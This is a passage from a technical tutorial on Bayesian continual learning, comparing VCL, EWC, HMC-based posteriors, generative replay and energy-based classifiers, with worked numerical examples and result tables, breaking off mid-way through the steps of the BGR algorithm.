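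Suppose a weight's mean moves by 0.2 and its standard deviation stays the same. The penalty is $0.04/0.02 = 2.0$ if the standard deviation is 0.1, and $0.04/2 = 0.02$ if it is 1. It is a hundred times larger for the weight with the smaller standard deviation, so $1/\sigma_{\text{old}}^2$ scales the penalty as $\lambda F_i$ does in EWC.

VCL also penalises changes in confidence. Widening a weight's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 with no change in the mean adds 0.81 to the penalty, while narrowing it to 0.05 adds 0.32.

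The expected loss is a sum over all the new examples, so a large dataset can easily outweigh the penalty on one weight. A pair of MNIST digits has about 12,000 training images, so a move with a penalty of 2.0 lowers the total objective if it reduces the average loss per image by more than 0.00017. Only a narrow old distribution can keep a weight near its old value when that much data favours moving it.

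### VCL's first results

Nguyen and colleagues also tested VCL with a coreset, a small stored sample of data from each old task. They held the coreset images out of the main training. Just before a test, they trained a temporary copy of the distribution on those images and used it only for predictions. This keeps the main recursion from counting any image twice.

The table gives average accuracy after the last task. Permuted MNIST had ten tasks and one shared head, and the other two benchmarks had five two-class tasks with a separate head for each. The notMNIST images show the letters A to J in many typefaces. Coresets held 200 images per task for permuted digits and 40 for split digits.

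| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST | Split notMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | 90% | 97.0% | 92% |
| VCL with coreset | 93% | 98.4% | 96% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 86% | 98.9% | 94% |
| EWC | 84% | 63.1% | 71% |

Without stored images, VCL beat synaptic intelligence on permuted digits and lost to it on the other two benchmarks. The penalty methods benefited from a search over $\lambda$. VCL has no such strength to set, which matters when old data can't be used for tuning. Coresets improved VCL on all three benchmarks. With 5,000 stored images per task, its accuracy on permuted digits rose to 95.5%, but it then relied heavily on replay.

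The EWC result that Nguyen and colleagues report on Split MNIST is hard to believe. Plain sequential training scored 84% or more on this benchmark in several other studies, and both Hsu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues got more than 97% with EWC. Nguyen and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 1 to 10,000 and saw little difference, so something else in their setup probably lowered EWC's score. The 34-point gap therefore isn't good evidence that VCL is better than EWC.

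Nguyen and colleagues also applied VCL to variational autoencoders, networks that learn to generate images from random noise. They trained one on the ten digits in turn, treating each digit as a separate task. With plain training, the network soon generated only images like the latest digit. It could still generate the earlier digits when trained with VCL, which did about as well as synaptic intelligence, or slightly better.

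### Longer training and unused units

Much of VCL's shortfall came from stopping training too early. In the Split MNIST experiment, training ran for 120 steps per pair of digits, each using the whole dataset. Swaroop, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning*, trained for 600 passes in batches of 256, or about 28,000 steps. They also used a less noisy way of drawing random weights and started each task with small standard deviations. Accuracy without coresets rose to 98.5% on split digits and 93% on permuted digits, where joint training of the same network reached 97%. Adding coresets raised accuracy on permuted digits to 94.6% but no longer helped on split digits.

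They found that on split digits only one of the 200 hidden units was active for each task, and that removing the inactive ones left the predictions unchanged. The KL term causes this. A hidden unit that reads a digit image has 784 incoming weights. If its outgoing weights settle near zero with small standard deviations, the unit can't disturb the predictions, and all 784 incoming weights can return to their prior, which lowers the KL term.

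Swaroop and colleagues thought this pruning might be useful because it leaves spare units for later tasks. But Loo and colleagues found that training can also silence a unit by giving it a strongly negative bias, a constant added to the unit's input. This bias ends up with a small standard deviation, so the next task can't easily raise it, and the unit stays off permanently. Large parts of a network can shut down this way after the first task.

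To fix this, they give every task its own scale and shift for each hidden unit. The network can then switch a unit off for one task without changing the shared weights, and switch it on again for a later task. This adds a few parameters per unit for every task, and it requires knowing which task each image belongs to.

### Between VCL and EWC

Loo and colleagues also multiplied the KL term by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$ the method is VCL. As $\beta$ shrinks, the best standard deviations $\sigma$ shrink so that $1/\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to $1/\beta$. Multiplying by $\beta$ cancels that growth and leaves a quadratic penalty around the latest weights, with strengths equal to the summed curvatures of the old losses. This is Huszár's single-penalty form of EWC.

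The factor $\beta$ controls how far from the mean the method measures the loss's curvature to estimate a weight's importance. VCL averages the curvature over the whole width of the distribution, while EWC measures it at a single point. Intermediate settings, with $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, performed best, although EWC's penalty is inaccurate far from the old weights, which might suggest that a wider average is better.

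The table shows average final accuracy from their experiments. CHASY is a set of handwritten symbols with only 16 training images per class. Split CIFAR had six tasks of ten classes each, and the mixed set combined eight image collections.

| Benchmark | VCL | Reduced KL term | Reduced KL term and task-specific scales | EWC, single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHASY, similar tasks | 78.4% | 88.9% | 90.9% | 73.4% |
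| Split CIFAR | 44.2% | 70.6% | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| Mixed images | 26.9% | 49.0% | 80.0% | 62.8% |

Plain VCL did worse than EWC on the larger image benchmarks. It beat EWC on a CHASY sequence of similar tasks, but on a second CHASY sequence, with very different tasks and equally few images per class, EWC led by 56.4% to 45.8%. Reducing the weight $\beta$ on the KL term helped everywhere but didn't catch up with EWC on the larger benchmarks, although in theory a small enough $\beta$ should match it. Loo and colleagues suspect that training becomes harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

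The task-specific scales added more than ten points on average to both VCL and the reduced-KL version, but only about two to EWC. This supports the explanation that silenced units were limiting the Bayesian methods' performance. The strongest results therefore come from a network that grows slightly with each task.

### Limits of Bayes' rule itself

Even with exact updating, one fixed network would have to fit every task. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues, 2025) points out that the recursion gives all tasks equal weight, including those that no longer matter, and that a network becomes overconfident when it sees the same data repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues show that VCL shares EWC's capacity problem. In the model that stores random patterns, VCL makes the same updates as EWC when the initial prior is ignored, so it runs out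 of room for new patterns equally fast.

Bonnet and colleagues approximate the posterior given only the last $N$ tasks. They multiply each update to a mean by that weight's variance, so weights with low variance change slowly, and at every step they pull the variance and the mean slightly back towards the prior. On a sequence of 200 permuted-digit tasks, this ended with higher accuracy than established penalty methods and learned the late tasks better. The network gradually forgets the oldest tasks by design, so the method suits a stream of changing data better than a system that must keep every ability.

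### Shared layers and heads are not independent

Chen and colleagues object to a step that VCL takes when tasks have separate heads. It treats the shared weights $\theta_S$ and the head $\theta_t$ as independent given the data:

$$p(\theta_S, \theta_t \mid D_{1:t}) \approx p(\theta_S \mid D_{1:t})\;p(\theta_t \mid D_{1:t})$$

The correct formula is

$$p(\theta_S, \theta_t \mid D_{1:t}) = p(\theta_S \mid D_{1:t})\;p(\theta_t \mid \theta_S, D_{1:t})$$

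in which the probable values of the head depend on the shared layers. A head is fitted to the features that the layers beneath it produce, so it can't be right regardless of what they are.

A network with one shared weight $s$ and one head weight $h$ shows the consequence. Its output is $h \cdot s$ times the input, and the first task needs an output of 2 for an input of 1. Training ends at $s = 1$ and $h = 2$, but $s = 2$ and $h = 1$ would do equally well, so the exact posterior has a ridge along the pairs whose product is 2. If the next task moves $s$ to 1.5, the exact posterior implies, without any old data, that $h$ should now be about 1.33. VCL stores only that $h$ is near 2, so it keeps that value and the output for the first task rises to 3.

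The objection is correct, but it covers only part of the problem. VCL's Gaussian treats every pair of weights as independent, including pairs within the shared layers. In the two-weight model, this replaces the long ridge with a separate bell curve for each weight. After the second task, the weights end at (1.99, 1.00), almost where EWC ended, while the exact calculation gave (2.96, −0.95). The missing link between heads and shared layers also cannot explain VCL's results on permuted digits, where all tasks share one head and accuracy was still four points below joint training.

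Chen and colleagues keep the independent Gaussians and look for a condition that makes the split between head and shared layers valid. According to their Proposition 1, the split is valid if the joint distribution of head, shared layers and data is the product of three factors: the prior for the shared layers, the probability of the data given those layers, and the probability of the head given the data alone.

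The proof takes one line because the last factor already assumes that the head depends on the shared layers only through the data. They interpret the middle factor as requiring that the shared layers be able to generate the data, so they train the classifier to model its inputs as well as their labels. This interpretation is more a motivation than a proof, since in the small example $h$ would have to change with $s$ however much the shared weight captured about the inputs. Richer features could still protect the old head by reducing the need for later tasks to change the shared layers.

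## Whether more exact Bayesian inference prevents forgetting

VCL approximates the true posterior over a network's weights with a separate bell curve for each weight. If this approximation causes the forgetting, a more accurate posterior should reduce it. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*. They first ran VCL on Split MNIST with one output head shared by all the digit pairs. Over ten runs, it retained the earlier pairs barely better than plain sequential training. Giving each pair its own head helped, although using each posterior as the next prior doesn't require separate heads. Kessler and colleagues suspected that the bell-curve approximation was causing the forgetting and looked for a way to avoid it.

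### Sampling the posterior of a small network

They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but very accurate way to draw samples from a distribution that has no simple formula. HMC treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for several small steps, then accepts or rejects the new position. The acceptance rule ensures the samples follow the true posterior in the long run.

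HMC produces a list of weight settings, but a list can't serve as the next prior. To sample the posterior after task 2, the algorithm has to compute the prior's density and its gradient at any weights it visits. Kessler and colleagues therefore turned each list into a formula by fitting a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves over the space of all weights. A mixture can have several peaks, which VCL's single bell curve cannot. The procedure was:

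1. Give every weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 0.1.
2. Run 20 HMC chains on the data of task 1, discard the first 1,000 steps of each and keep the next 10,000.
3. Fit the mixture to the samples, using held-out samples to choose the number of bell curves.
4. Use the mixture as the prior for HMC on task 2, and continue in the same way.

The test used five toy tasks in which the network classified points in the plane as circles or squares. The boundary between the two classes extended further to the right with each task. The network had a hidden layer size of ten and one output head, and it didn't receive the task identity. When Kessler and colleagues trained it on all five tasks together, its test accuracy was 1.0, so it could solve every task at once. Exact Bayesian updating, one task at a time, would have reached the same posterior as joint training.

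In the sequential experiment, over ten random seeds, the network still forgot the earlier tasks. It did little better than VCL with one head and clearly worse than VCL with separate heads. A second set of five toy tasks gave similar results.

Kessler and colleagues found that the HMC chains had converged and that weights drawn from the mixture classified the current task as accurately as the HMC samples did. They still attribute the forgetting to the mixture, because it removes probability from regions of weight space needed for the next task. They also tried a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a more flexible density, but its results depended heavily on the random seed and its samples predicted even the current task poorly.

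Good accuracy on the current task can't validate the estimated density, as the two-weight model shows. After the first task, the exact posterior is a long ridge along the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. Suppose an estimate of this ridge has the right width across the line but a standard deviation of only 0.5 along it, instead of 10. Its samples solve the first task exactly as well as samples from the true posterior, but the solution to both tasks, (3, −1), now lies more than five standard deviations from the centre. Training on the second task, which needs $w_1 = 3$, then ends at (1.54, 1.18) instead of (2.96, −0.95), and the model is wrong on both tasks.

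The experiment shows how hard the posterior is to approximate, since even a tiny network and an excellent sampler were not enough to prevent forgetting. It does not show that exact inference would forget, because HMC had the correct prior only for the first task, and every later posterior inherited the errors of a mixture approximation. Kessler and colleagues also conclude that VCL remembers earlier tasks because of its separate heads, not the posterior it carries forward. That seems too strong for Split MNIST, where plain training with separate heads scored clearly below VCL in most of the earlier comparisons, so the posterior probably helps too.

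### Limiting the error at each step

Melo, Abate and Gal (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, try to limit the error that VCL passes from task to task by rewriting its loss to use several past posteriors. With two, the KL term is half the divergence from the latest posterior plus half the divergence from the one before. The older posterior was computed before the previous task, so that task's data must also enter the loss, with half the weight of the new data. If all the posteriors were exact, this would give the same answer as ordinary VCL. An inaccurate posterior has only half its usual influence.

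On a harder version of Permuted MNIST, with one head and a limited store of old data, this approach ended at about 90% average accuracy, well ahead of VCL. A network that trained on stored data without a distribution over its weights forgot drastically. The distribution therefore helped, but the method still depends on replay.

Another compromise is to apply Bayes' rule only where it is manageable. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the lower-layer samples obtained from the original data and updates only the last layer as new data arrive. The lower layers then act as a fixed feature extractor, so new data can't improve the features.

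### Exact inference with the wrong model

Kessler and colleagues also studied a problem in which inference is exact, and the old task still suffers. A model has one parameter, the mean $\theta$ of a stream of numbers. The numbers in task 1 scatter around −1 and those in task 2 around +1. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior has an exact formula. If the prior is very broad, the posterior mean after $t$ numbers is simply their average, which each new number $y_t$ updates by

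$$\hat\theta_t = \hat\theta_{t-1} + \frac{y_t - \hat\theta_{t-1}}{t}$$

After 110 numbers from task 1, the estimate is about −1. The first task 2 number, near +1, raises it by only about 0.02, but after 110 numbers from task 2 it reaches 0. With 20 numbers from task 1 and 200 from task 2, the estimate ends at (−20 + 200)/220, or about 0.82.

| Numbers in task 1 and task 2 | Final estimate | Squared distance from −1 | Squared distance from +1 |
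|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 and 200 | 0.82 | 3.3 | 0.03 |

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the final posterior has a standard deviation of 0.07 in both cases, so it is tightly concentrated around a value that describes neither task. More accurate inference can't help because the posterior is already exact, and joint training on all 220 numbers gives the same estimate. The error comes from assuming that all the numbers share one mean. A model with two means, such as a mixture, could fit both tasks.

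Kessler and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks. Under simplifying assumptions, including a quadratic loss and optimal weights that drift slowly over time, they find that a much larger new dataset outweighs the prior and can cause forgetting. Drift alone also contributes to forgetting, because it widens the prior at every step and so gives old evidence less weight. Imbalance in dataset size matters much less when the tasks share a solution. In the two-weight model, exact updating on 20 examples of the first task and 200 of the second ends within 0.001 of (3, −1).

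### Forgetting as inconsistency

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact Bayesian updating does not forget, even if the model is wrong. The paper counts a learner as forgetting if its predictions change on average when it trains on data that it generated itself. Such data contain nothing new, so an average change means that the update destroyed information. This definition does not measure accuracy on old tasks, so the result does not contradict the example with one mean.

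In the coin example from the first section, two heads on Monday raise the probability that the coin is bent to 9/13, about 69%, so the predicted probability of another head is 35/52, about 67%. If the next flip is simulated from that prediction, a head would raise the probability of the bent coin to 77%, and a tail would lower it to 53%. Weighting the two results by 35/52 and 17/52 gives exactly 9/13 again. A learner that discards Monday's evidence, starting afresh from 50% and using only the latest flip, would get 60% after a head and 33% after a tail, which average 51% with the same weights.

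The general proof relies on the same cancellation. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the data, and simulation multiplies by it:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x)} = p(\theta)\sum_x p(x \mid \theta) = p(\theta)$$

The theorem assumes that the learner applies Bayes' rule exactly and predicts by averaging over its posterior. It does not need to assume that the model matches the world, because the simulated data come from the model.

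In the example with one mean, the model predicts more numbers near −1 after task 1. Training on simulated numbers of that kind leaves its average prediction unchanged, so it doesn't forget by the definition of Sanati and colleagues. When real numbers near +1 arrive, the estimate moves and the model does worse on task 1, which Kessler and colleagues call forgetting. Both descriptions are right. The posterior keeps the count and average of all 220 numbers, which is all that a model with one mean can use, but the model has no parameter to record that half of them came from a different source.

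| Learner | Accuracy on old tasks | Consistency with its own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes with a model that fits all tasks | Kept | Consistent |
| Exact Bayes with one mean for two different tasks | Lost | Consistent |
| VCL or gradient descent | Usually lost, at least in part | Inconsistent |
| A learner that never updates | Kept | Consistent |

A learner can therefore be consistent without being useful. By this definition, even a classifier that reverses all its predictions at every step doesn't forget, because simulated and real updates reverse them in the same way. Sanati and colleagues leave open whether exact Bayes is the only sensible update rule that never forgets.

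To measure inconsistency in a real network, they train many copies of it for $k$ steps, each on labels drawn from its own predictions, and compare the copies' average prediction with that of the original. The difference, which they call the propensity to forget, rose sharply at a task switch in a small classification test. It was also above zero when the data never changed, and networks trained most efficiently at a moderate value, so the lowest score isn't necessarily the best. The copies' inputs come from a validation set, so the measure can detect damage to an old ability only if that set includes inputs like the old ones.

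### What perfect memory requires

A theorem that researchers often cite against continual learning seems to rule out exact inference altogether. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) uses a pass-or-fail criterion for each task, such as a training error below some limit. It defines an algorithm as optimal if, for any sequence of tasks from a given family, its weights after each task meet the criterion for every task so far.

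They prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard when the family is rich enough for the passing sets to include every polytope (a shape with flat sides), or every member of another class of shapes made from flat pieces. It is NP-hard because it involves deciding whether such shapes overlap. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

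The result on memory assumes instead that some finite series of future tasks could single out any solution that fits the past tasks. An optimal algorithm must be able to reconstruct all of these solutions, except for differences between them that no task could detect. In the two-weight model, the solutions to the first task form the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. A later task might require $w_1 = 3$ or $w_1 = -7$, so the algorithm has to remember the whole line. EWC stores one point and two importance scores, which aren't enough to recover the line.

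Perfect memory in this sense does not require keeping the old data, since a single equation describes the line. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) gives an exact method of this kind for linear regression. It stores one solution and a list of the directions in which the weights can move without changing any old output. In the example, the solution is (1, 1) and the direction is (1, −1). Moving two steps along that direction gives (3, −1), which solves both tasks. The list never grows, because each task can only remove directions, but it starts out very large. For a linear model with 478,410 weights, as many as the network Li and colleagues used for Split MNIST, the list would hold more than 200 billion numbers after the first pair of digits.

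Peng and colleagues assume that one setting of the weights solves every task perfectly, and they point out that this assumption avoids the NP-hardness argument. It removes the need to decide whether such a setting exists. If none exists, no method can avoid forgetting, however much it stores.

Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate their hardness result with a linear model that must fit every example to within a fixed error, and conclude that even this simple case is NP-hard. But each example contributes two linear inequalities, and an algorithm that stored them all could use linear programming to find a common solution in polynomial time. The main difficulty in this example seems to be memory rather than computation.

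They also argue that their theorem explains why replay usually beats regularisation. Stored examples approximate the set of weights that still work, whereas a penalty assumes a particular shape for that set. The explanation is plausible and fits the benchmark results, but the theorem concerns optimal algorithms and doesn't establish which approximate ones work better.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, obtained a sharper bound on memory. They note that the earlier bound of Knoblauch and colleagues is roughly the memory needed to write down one solution, so it doesn't grow with the number of tasks, whereas theirs does. For some families of problems, a learner that sees $k$ tasks once each needs memory proportional to $k$, even though one function solves them all. Repeated passes through the sequence greatly reduce the memory needed. With $c$ passes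 and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, it scales with $(k/\epsilon)^{2/c}$, ignoring smaller factors. For 100 tasks and an error of 10%, that factor is 1,000 with two passes and 10 with six.

All these worst-case bounds rule out a compact method that succeeds on every possible sequence of tasks, but real tasks may be much easier. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng point out that learning theory also predicted that deep networks would be hard to train, yet gradient descent trains them surprisingly well. Kessler and colleagues see their experiment as consistent with Knoblauch and colleagues' theorem, but the experiment's five toy tasks were easy to solve jointly, and the poor density estimate is enough to explain the forgetting.

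### What to check before improving the posterior

The same network, with the same heads, should be trained on all the tasks together before more exact inference is tried. If it still does badly on one of them, a better posterior won't help. The network needs more capacity, an input that identifies the task, or separate outputs. If the old data is unavailable, this test has to use a substitute dataset, as tuning does, and a good result there doesn't guarantee good performance on the real tasks.

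If joint training works, the next step is to measure how much of the forgetting comes from summarising the old data. This can be tested on the substitute dataset by comparing two training runs on the second task, one that uses the approximate posterior as the prior and one that uses the first task's real data instead. Any large gap between the results comes from the approximation, and a better posterior can close only that gap. Reversing the order of the tasks provides a second test. Exact inference reaches the same posterior in either order, so a large difference between the two final networks suggests approximation error or random variation between training runs, which repeated runs can measure.

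Comparing the method with plain training on the same heads shows how much the posterior currently contributes. If separate heads account for most of the retention, improving the distribution over the shared weights may help little. Unequal task sizes are also worth checking, but only where the joint test shows that the tasks conflict.

The amount of computation may rule out HMC. With the settings that Kessler and colleagues used, 20 chains of 11,000 steps with 20 leapfrog steps each, HMC computes about 4.4 million gradients per task for a network with a hidden size of ten. If a few old examples can be stored, a coreset takes much less computation to try.

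## Making the classifier model its inputs

EWC and VCL summarise an old task through the weights that solve it. A network can also learn what the task's images look like. In generative replay, a separate network produces imitations of the old images, which go into the training data for later tasks. Bayesian Generative Regularization (BGR) instead trains the classifier itself to model its inputs. The hope is that features that can describe a whole image will survive later training better than features that only separate two labels.

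### A separate generator

In deep generative replay, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, pair a classifier with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a second network that learns to tell these images from real ones. The generator improves by producing images that the second network mistakes for real. When a new task arrives, training has four steps:

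1. The old generator produces images like those of the earlier tasks.
2. The old classifier labels them.
3. A new classifier trains on a mix of the new task's real data and the labelled imitations.
4. A new generator trains on the images in the same mix, so that it can imitate every task so far.

With $S_t$ for the classifier after task $t$, $G_t$ for the generator and $\ell$ for the loss on one example, the classifier minimises

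$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\ell(S_t(x),\,y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{t-1}}\big[\ell(S_t(x'),\,S_{t-1}(x'))\big]$$

where $r$ is the share of the loss that goes to the new task.

The second term resembles learning without forgetting, which compares the old and new networks' outputs on the new task's images. Replay compares them on imitations of the old images, so in the two-weight model it would reach the shared solution if the generator reproduced the old input. Shin and colleagues tested learning without forgetting with and without generated images, training on photographs of house numbers and then on MNIST. The plain version lost accuracy on the house numbers, while the version with generated images kept most of it.

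Replay depends on the quality of the generator. With a perfect one, it would amount to joint training. Shin and colleagues found that replaying random noise, labelled with the old classifier's outputs, did nothing to prevent forgetting on permuted digits. Errors can also build up, because each generator after the first learns partly from its predecessor's samples. On ordinary MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.81% to 98.56% across a chain of five classifiers, each after the first trained only on the output of the previous generator and classifier. But digits are easy to imitate, and van de Ven and colleagues warn that good generators are hard to train on complex data or one task at a time.

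### Replay as an estimate of the likelihood

Farquhar and Gal (2019), in *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*, derive replay from the same Bayesian starting point as VCL. If all the data were available, variational training after task $t$ would minimise

$$\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_t}\left[-\log p(D_{t'} \mid \theta)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $p_0$ is the original prior. The terms for old tasks are the problem, because their data are gone. VCL drops them and replaces $p_0$ with the last posterior, $q_{t-1}$. Variational generative replay (VGR), the method that Farquhar and Gal propose, keeps $p_0$ and estimates the missing terms from generated images.

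Farquhar and Gal call VCL and EWC prior-focused, and replay likelihood-focused. VCL goes wrong when its Gaussians misrepresent the old posterior, and VGR goes wrong when its generated images misrepresent the old data. Combining the two approaches would count each old example twice, once in the posterior and once through its generated imitations. Farquhar and Gal's hybrid therefore sets aside part of each dataset for the generative model and computes the posterior from the rest. Nguyen and colleagues hold out their coresets in the same way.

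VGR trains a new GAN for each task and keeps the old ones, so no generator can forget its task by training on later data. Keeping them takes more storage. For permuted digits, the layer sizes that Farquhar and Gal report imply about 1.5 million weights per generator, compared with about 90,000 connections in the classifier. Before each task, the stored generators produce 6,000 new images per class.

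Farquhar and Gal also compared how uncertain VGR and VCL were about data from each task. VGR was confident on tasks it had trained on and uncertain on the others, as it should be. After the first task, VCL's uncertainty no longer distinguished the tasks it had trained on from the rest.

### Generators forget too

Storing one generator per task takes a lot of memory over a long sequence of tasks, and a single generator trained on each task in turn forgets earlier tasks like any other network. *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (2023) addresses this problem for diffusion models, which produce much better images than the early GANs. It trains the new model on the old model's finished images, as in standard replay, and also trains it to match the old model's output at every stage of image generation.

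A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, it receives a mixture of an image $x_0$ and Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

and has to predict the noise. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards 0 as the step $t$ increases, so late steps contain almost no trace of the image. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

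Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, found that this kind of training makes EWC easier to improve. When the input is nearly all noise, the best prediction is almost the input itself, whatever the picture was. The network only has to copy its input at the right scale, and if it behaves roughly like a linear function there, every example pushes the weights along the same line. Each gradient $g$ is then a multiple of the average gradient $\mu$, and the whole empirical Fisher matrix reduces to

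$$F \approx c\,\mu\mu^\top, \qquad c = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu\cdot g)^2\right]}{\lVert\mu\rVert^4}$$

A matrix of this form has rank 1, so the penalty acts only along the direction $\mu$ and becomes $\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\,\big(\mu\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)\big)^2$. It needs one stored number per weight, as ordinary EWC does, plus the constant $c$.

In the two-weight model, every gradient of the first task points along (1, 1). A rank-1 penalty therefore resists only changes in $w_1 + w_2$, so training on the second task can reach (3, −1), which it can't do with separate importance scores. But the direction comes from an average, so if positive and negative errors cancelled exactly, $\mu$ would be zero and the penalty would vanish.

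Wang and colleagues checked the approximation on a diffusion model small enough that they could compute the full matrix. The matrix's largest eigenvalue (the strength of its main direction) was typically 10 to 100 times the others. Ordinary EWC's diagonal scores had a relative error close to 1 at every noise level, meaning they missed nearly all of the matrix.

They then trained image generators on sequences of classes, with five tasks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 20 tasks for ImageNet. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

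| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (32 × 32 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 penalty alone | 65.2 | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Generative distillation alone | 10.1 | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Distillation and ordinary EWC | 14.3 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Distillation and rank-1 penalty | 7.6 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Joint training | 2.6 | 23.3 | 11.7 |

The rank-1 penalty helps only alongside replay. Wang and colleagues think that the solutions to different tasks lie too far apart for a penalty to bridge, and that replay brings them closer together. Average image quality was worse with ordinary EWC than with distillation alone. Even the best combination falls far short of joint training on ImageNet. The scores measure image quality, not how much a classifier trained on those images would remember. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) continues this work on combining diffusion replay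 with Fisher penalties.

### A classifier as an energy-based model

The scores a classifier already computes could also serve as a model of its inputs. In the first section's example, an image with scores of 2 and 0 got label probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so it treats scores of (2, 0) and (5, 3) the same.

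Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, put this spare freedom to use. They read the scores as a joint distribution over images and labels:

$$p(x, k) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ is the sum of $e^{f_k(x)}$ over all labels and all possible images. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels $Z$ and gives the softmax formula, so the classifier is unchanged. But the shift from (2, 0) to (5, 3) now matters, because it multiplies the image's unnormalised joint scores by $e^3$, or about 20. These models are called energy-based after physics, where states with lower energy are more probable, and the energy here is the negative of the score.

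In a simple example, there are only two possible images. Image A has scores (2, 0), so the sum of its exponentiated scores is $e^2 + e^0 = 8.39$. Image B has scores (0, 0) and a sum of 2. Then $Z$ is 10.39 and the model gives A a probability of 81%. Raising both of A's scores by 3 increases that to 99%. Raising all the scores of both images by the same amount leaves A's probability unchanged.

For real images, nobody can compute $Z$. There are more than $10^{1800}$ possible pictures of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey. Training gets around this because the gradient doesn't need the value of $Z$. Write $F(x) = \log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$ for the total score of an image. Then

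$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = \nabla_\theta F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta F(x')\right]$$

Each update raises the scores of real images and lowers the scores of images drawn from the model. If A makes up 60% of the data in the example and the model gives it 81%, the two pushes on A's score add up to 0.60 − 0.81 = −0.21. The score falls until the model produces A as often as it appears in the data. Contrastive divergence is the practical version of this rule, which draws the model's images from a short run of an approximate sampler.

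### Drawing images out of a classifier

The sampler uses Langevin dynamics. It starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels, with the weights fixed, in the direction that raises the score:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\nabla_x F(x) + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise, $\alpha$ the step size and $\sigma$ the noise level. With tiny steps, noise matched to the step size and enough time, the images follow the model's distribution exactly. Practical samplers don't come close to meeting these conditions. Grathwohl and colleagues used a step size of 1, for which the exact method needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. That would swamp pixels that range from −1 to 1, so they used 0.01. The result is closer to climbing to a nearby peak of the model's probability density than to sampling from it.

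Starting every sampling run from noise takes many steps. In *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch (2019) keep a buffer of past synthetic images and start 95% of the runs from these images and the rest from noise. Grathwohl and colleagues found that training without a buffer needed at least 80 sampling steps per update to be stable. Training with a buffer needed 20 steps but was less stable.

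Because the sampler is biased, Grathwohl and colleagues don't use it to train the classification part of the loss. They split the joint likelihood as $\log p(x,k) = \log p(k \mid x) + \log p(x)$, train the first term exactly with the usual classification loss, and use synthetic images only for the second. Their network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the same network trained only to classify. When they modelled the images of each class separately, with an unknown normalising constant for each class, accuracy was 30.1%.

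### The steps of BGR

Chen and colleagues published BGR at ICML in 2021. It extends VCL by also treating the classifier as a generative model of its inputs. The 2020 version, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Generative Regularization*, contains the full gradient and settings.

BGR has one algorithm inside another. The inner one draws synthetic images together with labels. It alternates between the two, which is known as Gibbs sampling:

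1. Take an image from the buffer or, with a small probability, start from random noise.
2. Compute the label probabilities for this image and draw a label $k$ from them.
3. Change the image by $\alpha\,\nabla_x f_k(x) + \sigma\varepsilon$ and clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then return the image and its label and store the image in the buffer.

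Averaged over the labels drawn in step 2, the change in step 3 equals $\alpha\,\nabla_x F(x)$, so the updates follow the gradient of the same total score as in the method of Grathwohl and colleagues, but with more noise.

The outer algorithm trains the network on task $t$:

1. Draw a set of weights from the current distribution $q_t$.
2. Take a batch of real images and labels from $D_t$.
3. Run the inner algorithm with these weights to get a batch of synthetic images and labels.
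4. Compute the gradient below, averaged over several draws of the weights.
5. Update the means and standard deviations with Adam, and repeat.
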